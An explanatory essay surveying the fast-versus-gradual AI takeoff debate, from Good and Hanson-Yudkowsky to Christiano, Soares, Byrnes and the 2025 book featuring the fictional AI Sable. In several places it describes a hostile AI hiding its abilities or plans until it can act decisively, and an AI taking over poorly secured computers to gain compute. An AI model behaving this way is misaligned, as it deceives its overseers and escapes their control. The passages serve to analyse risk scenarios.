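# Fast and gradual AI takeoff: what each view predicts about AI that improves AI

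## What do "fast takeoff" and "gradual takeoff" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect advanced AI to transform the world disagree about how that period will go. People with the *sudden-jump view* expect AI's capability or impact to leap far past that of any earlier system. People with the *gradualist view* expect each system to be only somewhat better than the last, though they allow that the pace may become very fast. Much of the dispute is about what happens once AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

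Writers usually say that takeoff starts at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends at superintelligence. AGI is an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and a superintelligence is an AI far better at such work than any person. Neither boundary is sharp. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calls both terms "very slippery" in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, and prefers to define takeoff by what AI does to the outside world.

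### How AI systems improve, and how they can improve each other

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A process called *training* sets these numbers, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples or practice tasks and, after each batch, adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's answers.

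*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. A developer who wants a better model can buy more compute, or look for better methods and data that give the same capability with less compute. Improvements of the second kind are called *algorithmic progress*. A slide presentation, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, defines *effective compute* as compute times the quality of the algorithms, so a laboratory that doubles its hardware and halves the compute its methods need has four times the effective compute.

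AI already helps with this work. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples going back a decade. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better procedures for adjusting a model's numbers during training. In 2022 they used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in most of a model's arithmetic. By 2026 AI was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains where this might lead. If a coding assistant does 1% of the work of building the next model, that model arrives slightly sooner. A later assistant might do 5% or 50%. An AGI could by definition do all of it, and a company could run millions of copies for much less than it would cost to train millions of employees.

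*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Ord uses the phrase very broadly, to include a laboratory where people still do almost all the work and loops whose gains soon die out. A *software intelligence explosion* is a much stronger form, in which better software alone produces a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Which of these happens depends largely on how fast research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

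### Where the dispute comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that the argument assumes this step repeats, with each machine building a better successor. The argument does not establish how long each step takes or how capable the machines just short of ultraintelligence would be, and later writers have mostly disagreed about these two questions.

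In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson argued for the gradual view, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated and extended in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in writing in late 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* records their first meeting, held on a Discord server on 14 September. The positions were less absolute than the labels suggest. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

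### Jumps, calendar time and the number of leaders

"Fast" and "slow" conflate three questions: whether capability rises in jumps, how much calendar time takeoff lasts, and whether one project or many lead it. When Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position in 2008, he described a single computer that could go "in a few days" from below human intelligence to smart enough to take over the world. That takeoff is fast in all three senses, so nobody needed separate words for them. But a takeoff can be fast in one sense and not in another, and several present-day positions make sense only if this is true.

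Whether there is a jump depends on what one measures. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which people can observe only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, even though the growth rate is the same. It therefore helps to distinguish a jump in capability from a jump in impact, as the compute-centric presentation does with the terms "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed".

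The timescales attached to these terms have changed. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the definitions from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotra's more recent usage covers a much narrower range. She supposes that AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028. On the fast view, AI that improves its own software then becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and needs only months, weeks or days more to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production before the self-improvement loop takes hold, and the same transformation takes years. Both scenarios would fall at least partly in Bostrom's moderate range. A reader who sees "slow takeoff"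 in recent writing should therefore think of years, possibly only a few.

A takeoff can have no jumps and still be over in months. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, a little over three times as many. Developers could train models at every size in between and find each one slightly better than the last. If they triple the size of their training runs each year, they cross the gap in about thirteen months. If algorithmic progress also doubles the efficiency of their methods every three months, they cross it in under four. Some forecasters do expect a takeoff that is both fast and smooth. Even in the fast scenario described in Planned Obsolescence, AI's cognitive capabilities would rise "rapidly but smoothly" from 2026 through 2029. The abrupt change in that scenario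 is in physical technology, which is what people outside the AI companies would see. A takeoff could conceivably also be slow but have large jumps, with years of stagnation between them.

The remaining question is whether one project gets far ahead of the others, which Yudkowsky called "Local vs. Global Takeoff" in 2008. Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead of the rest, including how much competitors' resources differ, how easily information leaks, and how far quality depends on a few crucial choices. Jumps in capability favour a single leader if rivals cannot copy them quickly. Smooth progress can also produce a single leader if it is fast, because a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. A project six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it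 doubles every month. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

These distinctions affect how people can prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten, in a long takeoff with many participants, people can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and involve governments, though no single actor controls the outcome. A sudden takeoff gives little warning, and whoever gets there first controls the process, so the methods for keeping the AI safe have to be ready beforehand, with no chance for trial and error.

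### Christiano's output-doubling test

To make his view testable, Christiano predicted that world output (the total value of what the world produces in a year) will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. By this definition, a takeoff is "slow" if the four-year doubling comes first and "fast" if it does not.

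Even the slow case requires much faster growth than today's. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in four years when (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, which gives *g* ≈ 0.19, or 19% a year. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in one year takes 100% growth. So in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy grows at six times its present rate for four years before growing more than thirty times as fast as now.

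The historical record supports gradual acceleration, except in the distant past. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The group found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back involve a lot of guesswork. But these periods include the spread of farming and the first cities, and a sceptic of gradual takeoff may argue that such transitions are a better comparison for AI than the smoother growth since.

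"Slow" here refers to the order of events, so a slow takeoff can look fast to anyone living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and the output of AI triples every year. The figures below assume that human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
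| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output doubles in the final year. It almost doubles over the four years before that, and would fully double if the table included ordinary growth in human output. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, although AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. An equally smooth process that ran somewhat faster would count as a fast takeoff. If AI output had quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling would have begun when AI produced half as much as people did, after four years in which total output grew by a factor of only about 1.5.

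Christiano expected the slow order because weaker AI comes before stronger AI and is still very useful. A system too weak to bring about 100% growth might be strong enough for 50%, and he thought the gap between the two would probably be years. On his view, earlier systems would therefore have changed the world a great deal *before* superintelligence arrived, whereas on the sudden-jump view it could arrive in a world that looks fairly ordinary. Christiano summarized this by saying that "slow takeoff" means AI matters sooner. Yudkowsky thought this phrasing unfair because it assumes a fixed date for superintelligence, and people who expect a slower takeoff usually expect that date to be later. Cotra also allows that a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for fully automated science.

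Yudkowsky mainly objected to using output at all. He expected it to stay on trend, growing around 5% a year, until a superintelligent AI abruptly ended the world. Useful AI might exist well before then and barely show up in the statistics. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little when approval takes up most of the time. An AI might also hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before the AI can build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to hide its abilities for a year, during which growth would look disappointing.

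This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by economic output, but a much weaker argument for jumps in capability, because slow regulators would hold output down whether AI improved smoothly or in leaps. A four-year doubling of output would count heavily against Yudkowsky's expectations, but the absence of one would mean only that AI's economic effects arrived late or that takeoff was short. It would leave open whether any system had leapt past its predecessors.

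### Secrets, engineering effort and the chain from effort to effect

The disagreement about output stems from one about how inventions happen. The investor Peter Thiel calls an important truth a *secret* if it is undiscovered or known to few and gives its holder an edge. If there is still a secret to building intelligent machines, a small group might find it and move far ahead of everyone else. *Insight concentration* is the share of total progress that comes from a few large ideas rather than many small ones. *Engineering effort* is the rest of the work: building and debugging systems, running experiments, gathering data, and making the many small adjustments that a good idea needs to work.

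Hanson was arguing about insight concentration in 2008, before the term existed. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community of makers and users, rather than just a few key ones. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the Wright brothers as a test case. Yudkowsky argued that the brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, and that enlarging earlier failures would not have produced it. Christiano granted that the brothers knew something others did not, but replied that an aeroplane had to become much better before it was worth much, and that the improvement took an industry.

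The two sides disagree about how effort produces ideas, how ideas produce capability, and how capability affects the world.

Christiano expects big rewards to attract many people to search for new ideas, leaving few major ones undiscovered. Yudkowsky doubts that adding people helps that much, because he thinks a core research team often works no better with more than about fifty people.

Gradualists expect a system that lacks the latest improvement to be slightly worse than one that has it. Yudkowsky answers that a system with nineteen of the twenty critical insights may have less than 95% of the ability of a system with all twenty.

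Gradualists and Yudkowsky disagree about how an AI's effects depend on its capability. Gradualists expect a slightly worse AI to be nearly as useful. Yudkowsky expects effects to change sharply at certain thresholds. For example, an AI that can conceal only 95% of its plans has reason to wait until it can conceal all of them before acting.

Recursive self-improvement turns the chain into a loop, because capable AI can contribute research effort. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected this loop to produce a curve that is either "flat" below some threshold or "FOOM" above it. Christiano's reply, which was and still is the standard gradualist one, is that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. A person can agree with one view about one link in the chain and the other view about the next. For example, in the fast scenario in Planned Obsolescence, capability rises smoothly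 but physical technology advances in sudden jumps.

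## Why expect a few insights to cause a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky thinks that small differences can become large ones at every link in this chain. He first argued this at length in his 2008 debate with Hanson. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast the argument as a question about returns, meaning how much more thinking power an AI gets by using what it has to improve itself. He introduced the paper as a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate. He defended much the same view against Christiano in 2021.

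In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky defines an *insight* as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. They keep acquiring special cases until these cover nearly every problem they meet, but they never discover general addition. A creature that discovered it could solve all the old problems and any number of new ones. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought AI was still in roughly the same position as those creatures, because it had memorised shallow patterns from enormous datasets and researchers had yet to find whatever lets people apply one mind to almost any subject.

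### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely capable one. He doubts that the earlier AI will matter nearly as much, because slightly worse ideas could make a system much less capable, and even a slightly less capable system could have much less impact.

A few insights could cause a sudden jump if an AI needs many ideas in place before it works well. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that does not work until its builders learn about batch normalization. This technique keeps the signals inside a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, in a range where training goes well. Such a system might contain nineteen of the twenty critical ideas and have almost no ability. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the best system in a field, because the people working on that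 system have already found the easy improvements.

A small gap in ability can become a large gap in usefulness. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it 90% of the time. An employer would have no use for the first AI but might replace a worker with the second. An AI with 98% accuracy per step would finish the job 13% of the time, and one with 99% would finish it 37% of the time. Whether usefulness jumps therefore depends on whether anyone builds these intermediate systems. Someone probably will if reliability comes from many small ideas, but a single idea that cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.1% would skip them.

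Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that gradualists need a further premise about how ideas arrive. He said he was only describing possible histories in which a close technical precursor exists and has little effect, but he also thought such histories were common. He asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas, appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. If he is right, the years before the jump could look ordinary. There might be no precursor that had 90% of the decisive system's technology and earned a trillion dollars, and people might recognise the precursors that did exist only afterwards.

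### A chain reaction below and above one

Yudkowsky's usual illustration of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is 0.99, a single neutron leads to 0.99 neutrons, then 0.98, then 0.97, and so on. The reaction dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 neutrons. If *k* is 1.01, each generation is 1% larger than the last, and the thousandth generation alone has 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 neutrons.

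The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first human-made reaction of this kind in December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass *k* = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His team then pulled out the last neutron-absorbing rod in stages. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off, until a final pull of twelve inches raised *k* to 1.0006 and the count kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times, before Fermi shut the pile down. Someone who expected the 57th layer to behave like the first 56 would not have predicted this growth.

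For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, as Yudkowsky describes it, progress fizzles because the easy discoveries run out so fast that millions of copies of a great scientist achieve little more than one would. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI grows along with the world economy and speeds it up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that world output would eventually double every one to twelve months. If *k* is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short, a single AI can get far ahead of everyone else.

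Yudkowsky used the same example to answer Christiano's point that mediocre self-improvers will come first. A pile with *k* = 0.999 does come before an almost identical pile with *k* = 1.001, but the two behave completely differently. The mediocre AI might come first by only a month, or an hour.

But growth past the threshold can still be slow. At *k* = 1.01, the number of neutrons takes 70 generations to double. If AI improved at that rate, the speed of growth would depend on the *generation time*, the time an AI needs to build its successor. Capability would double in three days if the generation time were an hour, and in 35 years if it were six months. Fermi's pile was manageable because about 0.6% of its neutrons came out late, which lengthened the average generation, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the count would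 have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

A sudden jump therefore needs a short generation time, a large *k*, or both. Yudkowsky expects both. An AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. If it could reinvest its gains every hour, a gain of 0.1% an hour would compound to a roughly 6,300-fold increase in a year.

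The example also gives gradualists some support. One neutron leads to 10 in total at *k* = 0.9, to 100 at 0.99 and to 1,000 at 0.999, so anyone who watched where the count levelled off could see the threshold coming. People might get a similar warning from AI if *k* rises in small steps. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy, and points out that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. Another important difference is that a pile keeps splitting identical atoms, whereas an AI needs a new idea each time, so *k* will fall if new ideas become harder to find. The chain reaction shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it is not evidence of whether AI has one or how close it is.

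### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a boundary of this kind comes from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated a few million years ago. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same anatomy. Yet people have landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have not made even a tenth of the progress needed to do so.

Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees too recently for natural selection to have built a new kind of brain. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, Yudkowsky calculates that this takes 875 generations, and about 94% of such mutations disappear before they spread. Only a few hundred thousand generations have passed since the split, which is enough for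 a few hundred such mutations to spread one after another, although many unrelated ones can spread at the same time.

Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and those brains could also do nuclear physics, although they were never selected for it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a mind that can handle a chimpanzee's problems can produce one that can handle almost any problem. If evolution produced such a change, AI researchers might find one too.

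He also sees no sign that intelligence became harder to improve as it increased. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each gain had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer. The growth of the brain supports the same conclusion. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worthwhile, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller and use less energy. Brains grew instead, so the improvements in their design probably made each additional bit of brain more valuable.

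Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over this period, which would mean that each unit of selection pressure produced a smaller gain. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did strengthen, but argues that returns cannot have fallen very far, because a mutation with a tiny benefit is unlikely to spread.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for having offspring, not for being useful, and that a process can steadily improve what it selects for while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness. If general intelligence makes AI more useful, they will try to get it as early as possible, even if it is somewhat slower or more expensive. The first general AI should then be quite weak, and better ones should follow gradually.

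Yudkowsky agreed that generality might well arrive early and in a weak form, but he denied that several years must then pass before superhuman AI. In his view, the human case shows that some small changes in design have very broad effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano had given a reason why the human case might not apply to AI, but had not proposed a relationship between effort and ability that both fitted the evolution of apes and predicted smooth progress in AI.

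Another explanation of the gap between people and chimpanzees is that human brains reached the threshold at which culture could accumulate, and that culture then made spaceships possible. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took part in the 2021 conversations, summarised it this way. If this explanation is right, much of the human advantage came from a one-time gain, which AI systems cannot repeat because they already learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013. He thought that chimpanzees who could pass on everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suggested that people might be only slightly past the threshold, because AIs could copy whole skills from one another, while people have to teach each other in words.

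The claim that minds with similar designs can differ enormously in ability survives these replies, but the claim about timing is much weaker. Developers test for usefulness at every stage, so they have a good chance of finding intermediate designs that evolution had no reason to keep. A single case is also little evidence of how long developers would take to get from one design to the next. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Hard takeoff* (2008) that the human case only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, because a few million years is long enough for a series of improvements that each led to another.

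Yudkowsky drew a prediction from it, writing in 2013 that if engineers could build something like *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed as long again to reach human level. If they did, he would conclude that they had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like it, just as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. In 2021 he described language models in much this way, as covering many subjects while lacking something deeper. He may be right, but this makes the prediction hard to test, because he can always attribute slow progress near human level to developers taking the wrong route.

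### Small teams and neglected ideas

For one project to get far ahead, it must also find the decisive idea well before its rivals do. Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that inventions sometimes take 20 or even 200 people. In *Hard takeoff*, he had earlier doubted that larger core teams help much, because researchers can share their thoughts only through speech and writing, which are slow. A thousand scientists who have together read every paper in a field cannot connect those papers as well as one mind that had read them all. Similarly, only a foolish manager would replace a programmer who has ten years of experience with ten programmers who have one year each. If this is right, a company with ten times the money cannot simply buy the missing idea.

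His limit of about fifty people is an impression, and he gave no data to support it. The limit also applies only to the people who have the ideas. They may work inside a large company and use its computers, as the small team behind DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo did.

Yudkowsky also doubts that investors fund the right approaches. If the gradualists are right, nobody should be able to spend $1 billion on the crucial route to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks such a gap is quite possible because investors crowd into popular approaches. Companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI research while the decisive prototype came from an approach that few of them funded. Christiano thinks investors become less likely to overlook the crucial route as the rewards grow.

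How long a team stays ahead depends on whether others can use its improvements. In Yudkowsky's example, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, which could not import human genes. The gap between AI projects would widen in the same way if they kept their work secret or if their designs were too different to exchange parts. Yudkowsky admitted that open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their developers shared code, had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. He still expected a single leader, because a large enough gain from self-improvement could turn a seven-day lead into one that nobody could close.

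### An AI that can redesign itself

In the 2008 debate, Hanson brought up an earlier attempt to use tools to build better tools. The engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote in 1962 that computers could support a rapidly improving set of tools. His team used its own inventions to develop more of them, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group of AIs to do better.

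Yudkowsky answered that an AI can use its output to improve itself much more directly than people can. Engelbart's inventions left his brain as it was. Farming, science and computers also helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or change the basic methods by which they thought. An AI could do the equivalent of all three and then begin the next round of research with a better mind.

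In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected AI that improves itself to either level off quickly or accelerate suddenly, which he called "FOOM". For AI to keep improving at a speed people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He expected the largest jump to come once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it.

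More hardware might also set off the process. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then gets far more computing power by renting it or taking over poorly secured computers. If 10,000 times as much computing power made the AI only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years, and every later improvement to its software would take effect on all of the new hardware.

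A commenter on the post pointed out a difficulty with the keyhole. People will do all the work of improving AI until it is good enough to help, so the process has to start at a human pace. Christiano argued similarly in 2021 that AI should overtake human researchers when it becomes about as fast as they are, which he thought would be when its capability was doubling in about a year. He saw no reason for this to wait until its capability could double in ten seconds. This reply is strong because, if AI's contribution to research grows from nothing, AI progress must pass through speeds that people can follow. How long it stays at those speeds depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

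Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress in the way this argument requires. He also would not have been surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before AI had automated much of AI research. When Christiano described AI doing all of that research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that would happen "after the end of the world". By 2026, AI was doing far from all of the work of AI research, but the help it gave fits Christiano's picture better.

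### Missing insights and steeper curves

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered a simpler account of the disagreement in 2021. As he described it, Christiano thinks people already have essentially all the fundamental insights that AGI requires, and the remaining work is a long and painstaking effort to scale up. On this view, the equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight has already happened, and Soares suggested that it was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing and progress will be quick once somebody finds them.

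Soares also thought the word "discontinuity" misrepresented his position. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says that different groups will build AI in different ways, and that each system will follow its own fairly smooth curve as its builders develop and train it. Some of those curves will be very steep at the start, just as a search engine improves enormously between not working at all and working a little. He therefore asks whether early AGI will come mainly from existing systems continuing along their curves or from new systems on steeper ones.

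The table gives an invented example. The established system starts with a capability of 100 and improves by 20% a year. The new system starts at 1 and doubles every month.

| Month | Established system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 105 | 8 |
| 6 | 110 | 64 |
| 7 | 111 | 128 |
| 9 | 115 | 512 |
| 12 | 120 | 4,096 |

Someone who follows only the best system available sees slow progress for six months and then an abrupt acceleration, even though neither system jumps. One month before the new system takes the lead, it is still clearly worse than the old one, and a company might reasonably decide not to release it.

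Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. She saw no reason to care about a jump within a single system's training unless it had that result. By her standard, the size of the jump in the example depends on how often people compare and release systems. The new system is slightly better than its rival if they release it in month 7, but 34 times as good if they leave it to train until month 12. Soares's argument therefore holds only if the new method improves faster than its developers and their competitors can react. He thought this could happen, and that a new system would sometimes surpass all human knowledge within an afternoon of becoming fully operational.

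In the years before such a jump, ordinary measures of progress would give little sign of it, because the leading systems would keep improving on trend while the important system performed badly or did not yet exist. Yudkowsky was similarly reluctant to predict what would happen before the jump. He told Christiano that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, an early AI coding assistant, stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano predicted that its value would start small and grow fairly smoothly. He complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted extraordinary events at the end and ruled out almost nothing beforehand. The complaint is fair, because when a theory allows so many histories, smooth progress is little evidence against it and a surprising event is little evidence for it.

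### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. Much of the book argues that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and it relies less on any particular account of takeoff than Yudkowsky did in 2008. They think it is easier to predict where AI development will end than when or how it will get there. The kind of AI has also changed, from the program Yudkowsky mostly wrote about in 2008, which understands and rewrites its own code, to AIs that companies "grow" through training and do not understand.

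The book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable as one way events might go. A company gives Sable new reasoning methods and runs it on a very large number of chips at once, and it becomes far more capable than the company realises. Until then, the world looks much like that of the mid-2020s, with companies competing to sell AI models that are useful but flawed. The jump in this version could therefore come from the leading companies and a descendant of their current products, without requiring a neglected research programme or a long period in which AI transforms the economy.

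Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that a method closer to how the human brain learns will overtake them. Even a mediocre language model can be useful, because it gets much of its ability by imitating what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes thinks it would achieve very little until its learning method was nearly right, and that by then it would be close to superintelligence. He guesses that getting from the first version that seems impressive to one that far surpasses people would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which is at most a year's work for 30 researchers.

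Byrnes's argument, unlike the one about nineteen insights out of twenty, gives a specific reason why there might be no useful precursors. He also makes a more definite prediction about the years before the jump. Language models may spread through the economy and attract most of the money and attention, while a small number of researchers will work on brain-like methods and have little to show for it until shortly before the jump. Steady progress in language models is compatible with this prediction.

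The human brain is good evidence that a learning method of this kind exists, but poor evidence for the figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which depends on how much engineering the method needs before it works well on computers. Byrnes's argument also assumes that language models will fall well short of the best human researchers. If they reach that level first, AI will already have changed the world by the time people discover the brain-like method, probably with AI's help, and the new system will be a much smaller advance over existing AI.

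## Why expect gradual gains from large engineering effort?

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff concerns the same period as Byrnes's forecast, the last years before AI far surpasses people. In a short post, *arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he reduces the case to two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. If both are true, the worse AGI will change the world before the better one arrives. Christiano thinks this reasoning fits the history of technology very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

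### A worse version at half the price

A weaker AI might come before a stronger one by five years or by five days. Christiano expects the longer gap because anyone who waits to build the stronger AI would lose to a competitor who builds the weaker one first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the owner would earn enormous profits during those six months. A government could likewise have bought a large military advantage sooner and for less money.

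Christiano answers most arguments for a sudden jump by saying that weaker AI will have a smaller version of the same effect first. Powerful AI may spread through the economy much faster than today's AI does, but AI of intermediate power will spread at an intermediate speed. An AGI may improve itself, but a worse AGI will do so more slowly. On this view, a jump requires everyone to put off building a product until even its first version would be a very big deal. Christiano thought Codex showed the usual pattern, since its developers released it when it was still close to useless.

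Yudkowsky responded to these arguments one by one in a commentary at the start of the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that somebody might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months, but said this would not change the outcome. In his view, the half-price argument works only if nothing changes sharply at a threshold, whether in the technology, the AI's abilities or the world it acts on, and if developers can control what they build. If any AI strong enough to transform the world is also too dangerous to use, a sensible owner will keep the half-price version switched off and earn nothing.

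These objections weaken Christiano's argument but do not defeat it. If intermediate systems work, the prospect of profit is a strong reason to expect that somebody will build and sell them. But it does not guarantee that they will work, and it influences only investors who already know roughly what half the money would buy.

### Hard work and crowded fields

In a September 2021 group conversation with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano supported his case with two broader beliefs: that making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that larger returns draw more people to the work. He was slightly less sure of the second. Either effect alone can prevent a sudden jump. If an advance takes a whole industry to exploit, rivals have time to notice it and join in. If it takes little work and is obviously valuable, somebody has probably made it already. A small team can get far ahead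 only with an advance that takes little work to exploit and that others have overlooked.

The valuable advances that are easy to exploit tend to be ones people have overlooked, because people use up the easy gains wherever they look. If one valuable advance in ten is easy to exploit and people overlook one in ten, this link makes the share that are both higher than the one in a hundred expected by chance. Christiano explained AlphaGo this way. Hardly anyone had been paying for better Go programs, so when a large laboratory took over from lone programmers, it found a great deal left to improve. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He did not expect people to neglect AGI as they had neglected Go.

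Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that the history of technology could support such a strong conclusion. He imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day let them build a bomb able to destroy a city. The first bomb's power would depend on that physics, and people could learn practically nothing about it from the modest effects of the first steam engine. Bensinger argued that the impact of the first AGI likewise depends on how general intelligence works.

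Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people often have to make estimates before they understand the mechanism. If one technology in twenty has had a sudden, large impact, he would start with about a 5% chance that AI will too, and revise the figure when he learned something specific. So far he had seen nothing about AI that resembled the discovery of new physics. Similarly, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did not see how he could set aside the historical record for AI without also believing every start-up that plausibly promises to revolutionise its industry.

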